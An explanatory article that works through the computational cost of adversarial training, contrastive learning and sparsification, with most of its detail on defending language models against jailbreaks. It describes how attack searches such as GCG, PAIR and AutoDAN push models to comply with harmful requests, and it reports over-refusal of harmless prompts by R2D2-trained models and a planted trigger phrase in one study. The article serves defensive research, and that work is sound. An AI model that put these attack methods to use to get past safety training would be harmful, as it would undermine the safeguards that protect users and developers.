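# The computational cost of adversarial training, contrastive learning and sparsification for large models

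## What the three methods do and how training cost is counted

Adversarial training, contrastive learning and sparsification are techniques for training neural networks, the programs behind modern language models and image recognisers. Adversarial training makes a network harder to trick, contrastive learning shapes how it represents its inputs, and sparsification removes most of its internal connections. People often call all three too expensive for large models, but "expensive" can refer to arithmetic, memory, time or money, and a method can increase one of these without increasing the others.

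Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. For example, an attacker might add a short string of odd-looking text to the end of a negative film review so that a language model labels it positive. Before each update, the developer runs a search, called the inner attack, for an alteration that fools the current model. The update then pushes the model towards the right label for the altered input. The aim is to minimise the model's error under the worst alteration within a permitted range. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model that labelled film reviews. A search for hostile suffixes succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model and 2% of the time after one form of adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from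 98% to 95%.

Contrastive learning trains a model to give matching inputs similar internal representations and unrelated inputs dissimilar ones. Suppose a batch holds four photographs and their four captions. The model turns each of the eight items into a vector (a list of numbers). The contrastive loss falls when the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for its caption, "a dog on a beach", and far from those for the other three captions. This training doesn't require category labels. After many such batches, the distance between two vectors reflects how similar their inputs are in meaning, which is useful for search and for any classifier built on top of the model. Each item is compared only with others in its batch, so the method works better with large batches, which need a lot of memory.

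Sparsification sets weights to zero. A layer that maps 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, of which 1.7 million remain at 90% sparsity. Developers can prune a finished model or train a sparse one from the start. They may want a model that is smaller and faster, or one that is easier to interpret, since a researcher is more likely to work out what a unit computes when only a few connections feed it. The zeros save time only if the graphics processor (GPU) has hardware and software that can skip them, because multiplying by zero otherwise takes as long as multiplying by any other number.

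### How a language model trains

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first replaces each token with an embedding, which in a large model is a vector of several thousand numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine the transformations.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, divides training into three steps that repeat until the data or the budget runs out. First, the forward pass runs text through the layers to produce a prediction, usually of the next token, and a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. The backward pass then computes gradients, working from the last layer to the first. A gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if one number in the model changed slightly. Finally, an optimiser,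 most often Adam, uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradients exist for the embeddings as well as the weights, and an attacker who has them can work out how to change an input to make the model fail.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

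### The compute rule

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A forward pass uses two FLOPs per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so processing T tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NT FLOPs. The backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs because it computes two sets of gradients for each layer. The gradients for the layer's inputs are used to continue the pass through the layer below, and the optimiser uses the gradients for the weights to update them.

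| Operation | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2NT |
| Backward pass, gradients for the inputs | 2NT |
| Backward pass, gradients for the weights | 2NT |
| Full training pass | 6NT |

The usual reference for this rule is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The split of the backward pass matters for adversarial training because the inner attack needs gradients for the input but not for the weights. One forward pass plus this partial backward pass takes about 4NT operations, which is the figure He and colleagues use.

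The baseline for everything that follows is a model of 8 billion parameters pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the smallest of the Llama 3.1 models:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs

Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, each seen once, takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOPs, which is 1.5 million times less.

The 6NT rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues count N without the embedding table, while a model's stated size normally includes it. They also leave out the compute for attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. In a forward pass, attention takes about 2 × layers × context length × width FLOPs per token, where width is the number of values in each token's vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 2 billion FLOPs per token to the 16 billion from the weights, a tolerable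 error in a compute budget. With 128,000 tokens it adds 34 billion, which makes 6NT the wrong formula at that length.

### Low-rank adapters

Much of the work to reduce the resources needed for training, including adversarial training, relies on low-rank adapters, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the pretrained weights and trained a small correction to them. For an input x, a layer with frozen weight matrix W computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx, where A is a short, wide matrix and B is a tall, narrow one. Their shared inner dimension, r, is the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. After training, the developer can add BA to W, so the model runs no slower than the original.

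Training an adapter saves less arithmetic than its small size suggests. The forward pass still uses every frozen weight, and the backward pass still has to carry gradients through every layer to reach the adapters below. The only large saving comes from not computing gradients for the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that for an n × n matrix, full fine-tuning needs 3n² multiply-and-add steps per token and LoRA with rank r needs 2n² + 6nr. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains under 1% of the weights but needs 67% as much arithmetic, or about 4NT floating-point operations instead of 6NT.

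Thinking Machines found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In some settings, adapters also worked less well with large batches than full fine-tuning did. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention weights, but in Thinking Machines' later experiments this did worse than adapting the larger feed-forward blocks, even when the number of trained weights was about equal.

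### Where the memory goes

Adapters are popular because they save memory. A GPU that trains a model has to hold the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's stored values, and the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass will need.

The first three depend only on the number of weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) itemises them for the common setup in which the passes use 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and the optimiser uses 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). Each trained weight needs 2 bytes for itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy, and 8 for the two running averages of past gradients that Adam keeps. The total is 16 bytes, and the 16-bit weight used in the passes takes up an eighth of it.

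*MegaTrain* (2026) omits the 32-bit copy of the weights and counts a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Some training software stores an extra 32-bit set of gradients for numerical stability, which raises the count from 16 bytes to 20. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these counts range from 96 to 160 GB, with 128 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

Activations depend on the data as well. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up every intermediate result in a standard layer and got, in bytes:

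s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the text length in tokens, b the number of texts processed together, h the width and a the number of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. The second term in the bracket comes from attention scores and grows with the square of the text length. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, recomputes those scores during the backward pass instead of storing them, so the term drops out. For one text of 2,048 tokens in a 32-layer model of width 4,096 with 32 heads, activations take about 31 GB if the scores are stored and 9 GB if they are recomputed. Llama's layers differ somewhat from the standard ones, so these figures are estimates.

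The table compares full fine-tuning with a rank-16 adapter on every layer. The adapter has about 44 million weights, an estimate scaled in proportion to rank from the 0.70 billion that Thinking Machines report for rank 256 on this model.

| Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 16 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 16 GB | 0.1 GB |
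| 32-bit copy of trained weights | 32 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 64 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Subtotal | 128 GB | about 17 GB |
| Activations, one text of 2,048 tokens | 9 GB | about 9 GB |
| Total | 137 GB | about 26 GB |

An Nvidia H100, the GPU on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, has 80 GB of memory, which is more than enough for the adapter run but too little for full fine-tuning.

The subtotals differ by a factor of nearly 8, which agrees with the saving given in *LoRAFusion* (2025). Measured savings are often smaller. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in which memory fell from about 60 GB to 23 GB. Optimiser memory fell by 25 GB, about 4 bytes per weight, so the full fine-tuning run probably kept Adam's records in 16 bits, giving it a smaller baseline than the table's. The reported saving from adapters therefore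 depends on what the comparison run stored.

The adapter does not reduce the memory used by activations, which grows in proportion to the batch size. With eight texts per batch, activations take up 73 GB of the 90 GB the adapter run needs, and the run no longer fits on the H100.

There are two standard ways to reduce activation memory. Gradient accumulation processes the texts a few at a time and sums their gradients before updating the weights, which leaves the total arithmetic unchanged. It suits ordinary training, where each text has its own loss, better than contrastive training, where the loss compares items across the batch. Activation recomputation stores only the input to each layer and runs the forward pass again, layer by layer, during the backward pass. In the eight-text example, this reduces activations from 73 GB to about 7 GB. The second forward pass raises the arithmetic for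 full training from 6NT to 8NT, an increase of a third. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30–40% increase in running time, close to this estimate.

### FLOPs, GPU-hours, elapsed time, peak memory and money

FLOPs measure the arithmetic a method requires, regardless of the hardware. GPU-hours measure how long the hardware was occupied, which also depends on how many operations each GPU completes per second. That rate varies a good deal. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists 1.46 million GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter model. By the 6NT rule, the larger model needed about 51 times the arithmetic, but it took only 21 times the GPU-hours, so each GPU was completing more than twice as many useful operations per second.

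Elapsed time is GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs, plus the time GPUs spend waiting for each other. Without any waiting, 1.46 million GPU-hours would take 61 days on 1,000 GPUs and six days on 10,000. The cost in dollars is GPU-hours times the price per GPU-hour. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $2.9 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments.

Peak memory is the most that any one GPU must hold at any moment. Unlike the other measures, it has a hard limit. A run that needs 81 GB on an 80 GB GPU stops, and the developer must change the method or spread the model over more GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to divide the weights, gradients and optimiser records evenly among GPUs. With eight GPUs, the 128 GB above becomes 16 GB on each, but this requires 50% more communication between them.

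A method can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on another. Recomputing activations saves memory but adds arithmetic. Korthikanti and colleagues saved memory by storing activations more compactly, which let them skip most of the recomputation and train a 530-billion-parameter model 29% faster on the same GPUs. When Hu and colleagues applied adapters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, they trained about one weight in ten thousand. Memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the frozen weights, but the time per token fell by only a quarter.

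The widest gap between estimated FLOPs and measured time comes from adversarial training. He and colleagues built a version that uses less compute and compared it with a standard one on a 3-billion-parameter model. They estimated that it needed 41% fewer FLOPs per step, but each step took only 12.7% less time on the GPU. Peak memory fell by 73.8%, from 56 GB to 15 GB. They attribute the small gain in time to overheads that do not shrink with the arithmetic, such as launching each operation on the GPU and moving data in and out of memory. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the same method cut estimated FLOPs by 31.5% and measured time by 31.8%, so the size of the gap is hard to predict without running the method.

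## Estimating the cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, f_θ the model and L the loss. E is the average over the training data, δ is the alteration to the input, and Δ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. The maximisation is the inner attack, and the minimisation is the weight update. Aleksander Madry and colleagues put adversarial training in this min-max form in 2017 for image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

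For images, Δ is usually a limit, ε, on how far each colour value may move. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which a viewer barely notices. Nobody can find the worst δ exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of small steps that each raise the loss. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a small random alteration to each.
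2. Run the batch forward, then backward, to get the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any that has gone beyond ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Run the altered images forward and backward once more, this time for the weight gradients, and update the weights.

With K = 7, the attack takes seven of the eight passes through the network. The next batch needs a new attack because it has different images and the model has changed.

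### Multi-step and free training of image models

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that adversarial training with K-step attacks takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. They cite two earlier projects on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. One used 10-step attacks and took 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. The other used 30-step attacks, took 31 times as much and ran on 128 GPUs.

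The K + 1 rule slightly overestimates compute because it counts each attack step as a full training pass. An attack step doesn't need weight gradients, which take up a third of the compute in a full pass, so seven steps should multiply training compute by 5.7 rather than 8. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step training, a ratio of 6.9.

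"Free" adversarial training uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the adversarial alteration to each image. This adds very little computation, because ordinary training already computes gradients through every layer and the method only has to extend them to the pixels. Each backward pass gives only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row, keeping the alteration each time. It then makes m times fewer passes over the dataset to keep the total computation about the same.

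With m = 8, free training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes. The resulting model classified 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the model from 7-step training and 0% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 86%, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. On ImageNet, free training took under 50 hours on four GPUs. The resulting model was 43% accurate under attack at ε = 2/255, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 76% to 64%.

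Free training was faster but somewhat less robust on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, it reached 32% accuracy under attack, while 2-step training reached 36% but took 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed this gap by using free training on a larger network, which took about 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one. Free training was still in use in 2025, when *Defense That Attacks* relied on it for its robust image models.

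### Single-step training

An older option, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less compute because it takes one large step instead of several small ones. Researchers had mostly dismissed it for training because the resulting models resisted single-step attacks but failed against multi-step ones. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that it worked if the step started from a randomly altered image instead of the original. Each pass over the data then takes as much compute as two ordinary passes.

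Wong and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 model with 45% accuracy under attack after 6 minutes of training, compared with 10 hours for free training. Much of that difference came from 16-bit arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes over the data, rather than from the attack used in training. When they applied the same techniques to the other methods, those became much faster too.

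| Time to reach 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 | Original code | With the general speed-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 7-step training | 4,966 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Free training, m = 8 | 674 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Single-step training | not reported | 6.3 minutes |

The general speed-ups and a smaller network made 7-step training 284 times faster. Switching from seven steps to one made training another 2.8 times faster. When comparing published timings for adversarial training, it helps to check that both runs used equally modern training code.

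The 45% target also favours the weaker, single-step attack. When Wong and colleagues trained for longer, 7-step training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while their best single-step model reached only 46.1%, in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, single-step training matched the robustness of free training, at about 43%, in 12 hours instead of 52, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 3.5 points lower.

### How single-step training fails

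Single-step training can fail through what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the model loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the attack it trains on, so the training loss does not show the failure. When they started the attack from the original image, their model had 85% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under a multi-step attack. Using too large a step had the same result.

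*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such a collapse. Accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass over the data. A rerun with more frequent checkpoints showed that most of the drop happened within 75 batches. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, so a developer watching the usual measures would have thought training was going well.

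*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to attacks that always have the same size. The model can lower its loss by handling alterations of that size without becoming robust to smaller ones. One of the paper's collapsed models withstood a single-step attack of size 6/255 but failed against one of size 2/255. The proposed remedy is to vary the step size according to how sharply the loss curves around each batch.

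Detecting a collapse takes little compute, but the test attack must be strong enough. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step attack on one batch after each pass over the data and stopped training when accuracy under it suddenly dropped, which left them with models at 39–40% robust accuracy. A weaker attack can miss the collapse, as in Pan's experiments, where accuracy under a 3-step attack rose to 86% while a 10-step attack was defeating the model. Teymourian and colleagues compare two gradients that single-step training already computes, one from the attack and one from the weight update. In the run they show, the gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies did.

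Pan's fix resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the method slightly beat a multi-step reference with about half the compute. It does not prevent collapse in plain single-step training, because there the running average loses its robustness as well. Six years after Wong and colleagues described the problem, training with a low-compute attack still needs either extra components or regular tests with a more compute-intensive attack, and a compute budget should include them.

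### Why attacks on text cost more

A pixel value can move from 120 to 121, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change fairly well. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and a user cannot type anything halfway between "dog" and "cat". An attacker who wants real text has to replace whole tokens, and each replacement changes the model's input a lot.

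Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^45 ways to fill a suffix of ten tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with suffix length. They consider the search too computationally intensive to run during training.

The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It looks for a suffix that makes a model comply with a harmful request. At each step, GCG uses one backward pass to shortlist token replacements, then runs several hundred altered prompts through the model to find the best one. These runs are needed because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

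These trial runs account for nearly all of the computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for five GCG steps, or 513 forward passes per step. They estimate that a complete attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, or several hundred steps at that rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

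### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model against GCG. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), saves time by continuing old searches when it can instead of starting new ones, an idea they took from free training. It keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with its current adversarial text. Before each update, it picks eight requests at random and improves the adversarial text of each with five GCG steps against the current model.

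Over the 500 updates that Mazeika and colleagues report, the method selects each place in the pool about 22 times and runs about 110 search steps on it in total. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The loss has three parts. The first makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

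The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) gives a consistent figure for R2D2 of over 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the run cost about $256. Running eight complete GCG attacks before each of the 500 updates would have taken 4,000 × 20 minutes, or about 1,300 GPU-hours, for the attacks alone.

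Xhonneux and colleagues describe R2D2 differently, with 2,000 updates and batches of 256. They measured 1,568 seconds per update on one A100, which would add up to 871 GPU-hours. They most likely timed an attack on all 256 examples, whereas R2D2 improves only eight at a time. The 128 GPU-hours are a better guide for budgeting because they come from the actual run.

He and colleagues built a version of R2D2 for text classifiers and separately estimated the cost of searching for adversarial inputs and the cost of updating the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the total was 3.75 × 10^15 FLOPs per 512-token training example. By the 6NT rule, the weight update accounts for about 2.3 × 10^13 FLOPs, or 0.6% of the total. This share was below 3% for all three models they tested.

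R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models then available. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

Later tests found that R2D2's compute-intensive search protected the model much less well against some other attacks than against GCG. When Dékány and colleagues attacked the model, GCG never succeeded, but requests reworded to be more persuasive succeeded 65% of the time. At least one of the attacks they tried worked for 77.5% of the harmful requests. The model also answered only 30% of a set of harmless requests, while a comparable model without R2D2 answered all of them.

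### A worked estimate

By the compute rule from the previous section, an attack step takes about 4NT and a full weight update 6NT. With k attack steps, the cost of adversarial training relative to ordinary training is therefore:

(4k + 6) / 6 = 1 + 2k/3

A GCG-style search consists almost entirely of forward passes, which take 2NT each. Five GCG steps take 2 × (2,565 + 5) = 5,140NT. The table below uses 250,000 evaluations for a complete attack, a round number within the range that Xhonneux and colleagues give.

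The last column gives an estimate for each method on the fine-tuning example from the previous section, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million tokens. The estimates assume the GPUs average the same throughput as in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B training run, about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOPs per GPU-hour.

| Search before each update | Search cost | Search plus update | Relative to ordinary training | Share spent on search | GPU-hours |
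|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6NT | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 gradient step | 4NT | 10NT | 1.7 | 40% | 1.6 |
| 8 gradient steps | 32NT | 38NT | 6.3 | 84% | 6.2 |
| 10 gradient steps | 40NT | 46NT | 7.7 | 87% | 7.5 |
| 5 GCG steps | 5,140NT | 5,146NT | 858 | 99.9% | 830 |
| Complete GCG attack | 500,000NT | 500,006NT | 83,000 | over 99.99% | 81,000 |

The estimated time for a complete attack is close to the measured time. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 50-token prompt, 500,000NT is 1.75 × 10^17 FLOPs, which takes 21 minutes at the assumed rate. Mazeika and colleagues measured 20 minutes, though on an older GPU and possibly with prompts of a different length.

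The GCG rows assume a new search for every training example. R2D2 avoids most of these searches by searching on only eight examples per update. Software can speed up the process further by testing many candidates in parallel and reusing calculations for the unchanged part of the prompt.

The compute needed for the update also varies between methods. Many developers train on the original input alongside the altered one to preserve ordinary performance, which doubles the update to 12NT. With eight attack steps, the total is then 44NT, of which the search takes 73%. For an eight-step attack on a language model's internal values, He and colleagues put the search's share at about two-thirds. Their attack enters partway up the network, so each backward pass can stop early.

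A low-rank adapter reduces the update from 6NT to about 4NT. With ten attack steps, this lowers the total from 46NT to 44NT, a reduction of 4%, whereas halving the number of attack steps reduces it by 43%. With GCG, the adapter has a negligible effect on compute, although it still saves memory. Any large reduction in compute has to come from the search, and the most direct way to achieve one is to attack the embeddings instead of the text, because embeddings can be changed by small amounts.

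## Replacing text attacks with continuous ones

A continuous attack changes the embeddings rather than the words, so it can follow the gradient directly without GCG's trial runs. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, so a user could not type the attack. Developers use continuous attacks only during training, hoping that a model that resists them will also resist attacks made of real words.

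### CAT

Xhonneux and colleagues call their main algorithm CAT, for continuous adversarial training. One update runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 examples, of which eight are harmful requests and the rest are ordinary conversations. Each harmful request comes with a harmful answer, ŷ, and a safe answer, y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Look up the embedding of every token in the harmful requests and add a small shift, δ, to each one.
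3. Run the model forward and backward to find how the probability of the harmful answer would change with each shift.
4. Move every shift slightly in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, and shorten any shift that has grown longer than ε.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Update the weights so that the model gives the safe answer despite the shifts.

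Steps 3 and 4 follow this formula, where E(x) is the embedded request, α is the step size and f_θ(ŷ | …) is the probability the model gives to the harmful answer:

δ ← δ + α × sign(∇_δ log f_θ(ŷ | E(x) + δ)), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i

The loss for the weight update has the same three parts as in R2D2:

−0.5 log f_θ(y | E(x) + δ) + 0.5 log f_θ(ŷ | E(x) + δ) − log f_θ(y_u | x_u)

In order, they favour the safe answer, discourage the harmful one, and train the model on an ordinary prompt, x_u, and its answer, y_u.

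The second term has no lower limit, so the optimiser can keep reducing it by making an improbable answer even less probable. In early experiments this term dominated the loss, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each of the first two terms, beyond which its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its normal size. R2D2 instead uses log(1 − f_θ(ŷ | …)), which levels off once the harmful answer is unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that too, but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

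For the 7-billion-parameter models, the radius ε was only 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, so replacing one word with an unrelated one could move the input about 20 or more times as far as CAT allows. It isn't obvious that training against such small shifts should protect a model from changes to whole words.

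### CAPO

CAT needs the ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also developed CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), which leaves them out. It runs the same attack but compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f_0:

h = log[f_θ(y | E(x) + δ) / f_0(y | x)] − log[f_θ(ŷ | E(x) + δ) / f_0(ŷ | x)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The quantity h measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much training has raised the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one. The loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, the value used for Google's Gemma, the target is 2, so the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss increases again when h exceeds the target, so it does not reward moving far from the original model.

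The original model receives the request without the attack, because attacking it as well made training unstable. This also saves compute, since a developer can calculate the original model's probabilities once for each request and store them. The paper's conference abstract uses the older names C-AdvUL for CAT and C-AdvIPO for CAPO.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the shift to an inner layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into lower layers, f, and upper layers, g, and attack the values that pass between them:

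min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

They argue that inner layers represent concepts more compactly than text does. An input might need elaborate wording that nobody has found yet to set off a harmful behaviour, whereas a shift in an inner layer may set it off directly. Some inner states don't correspond to any possible input, so the model also learns to resist attacks that could never happen. In their experiments, LAT usually balanced accuracy and robustness better than training with attacks on the input. Under some settings, though, both kinds of training made a language model more responsive to a trigger phrase the researchers had planted in it.

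This version of LAT is untargeted, meaning that the attack is optimized only to make the right answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024) instead aim the attack at a particular harmful answer, as CAT does. For Llama 2, they attack layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit on the size of the attack at each layer. They change activations only at the positions that hold the request, because the attacker and the model train on different answers to it.

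On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with a version that attacked both the embeddings and the inner layers. The attacks multiplied the number of passes through the model by nine. Training against these attacks cut GCG's success rate from 3.9% to 0.9%, and that of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, from 14.3% to 3.3%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

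### The original experiment

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and CAPO on two of them. They stored the frozen weights in 4 bits and trained low-rank adapters on every linear layer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 4-bit storage reduces the memory needed for the weights from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic in the attack.

They used the first 40 requests in the HarmBench test set. Besides GCG and PAIR, they tried AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and an in-context attack, which places 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". The table gives percentages before and after training.

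| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 42 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 42 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 85 → 0 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 85 → 17.5 | 97.5 → 90 |
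| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 97.5 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

The training clearly protected against GCG and AutoDAN, although it used neither attack. It also protected Zephyr strongly against PAIR, but PAIR still succeeded against Mistral for 31 of the 40 requests. The R2D2 model stopped GCG and AutoDAN completely but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. Its PAIR figure is uncertain because the paper gives 40% in the text and 60% in the results table.

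With 40 requests, each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the measured rate, and the true rate could be as high as about 7% even if no attack succeeds. The models also lost more ability in conversation than on multiple-choice tests. Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 60.3 to 56.7, while its score on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of 10, fell from 7.28 to 5.51.

When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, so nearly all of the robustness came from training against the attack. With a single-step attack, the rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, although Gemma lost slightly more accuracy on ordinary tests. If this held for other models, it would remove most of the remaining computational overhead, but they tested it only on one small model and only against GCG.

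They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the continuous attack as a quick substitute for GCG in evaluation. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

### How much compute does it save?

Xhonneux and colleagues compare the computation each attack needs by counting forward and backward passes. The five GCG steps that R2D2 takes on an example need 2,570 passes, 128.5 times as many as the 20 needed for ten continuous steps. For the whole training run, they report a factor of 299.

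The factor of 299 is the ratio of R2D2's 165.6 million passes to CAPO's 553,000. CAT needed 234,000 passes, which would make the factor 708. These totals depend on the amount of training as well as the type of attack. In this count, R2D2 attacks 64,000 examples, CAPO 23,040 and CAT 6,240. R2D2 attacks 2.8 times as many examples as CAPO and uses about 108 times as many passes on each, which multiply to the factor of 299.

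The count for R2D2 is probably too high, because it is based on a longer run with larger batches than Mazeika and colleagues describe. The 4,000 five-step attacks in their run would need about 10 million passes, 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's.

The reductions are different when measured in time. Sheshadri and colleagues counted over 700 times fewer passes for their version of LAT than for R2D2, but it used only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. For CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per update on one A100, so 780 updates take 42 minutes. That is about 185 times less than the 128 GPU-hours Mazeika and colleagues used for R2D2, though the two runs differed in text length, the number of weights trained and how they used the GPUs.

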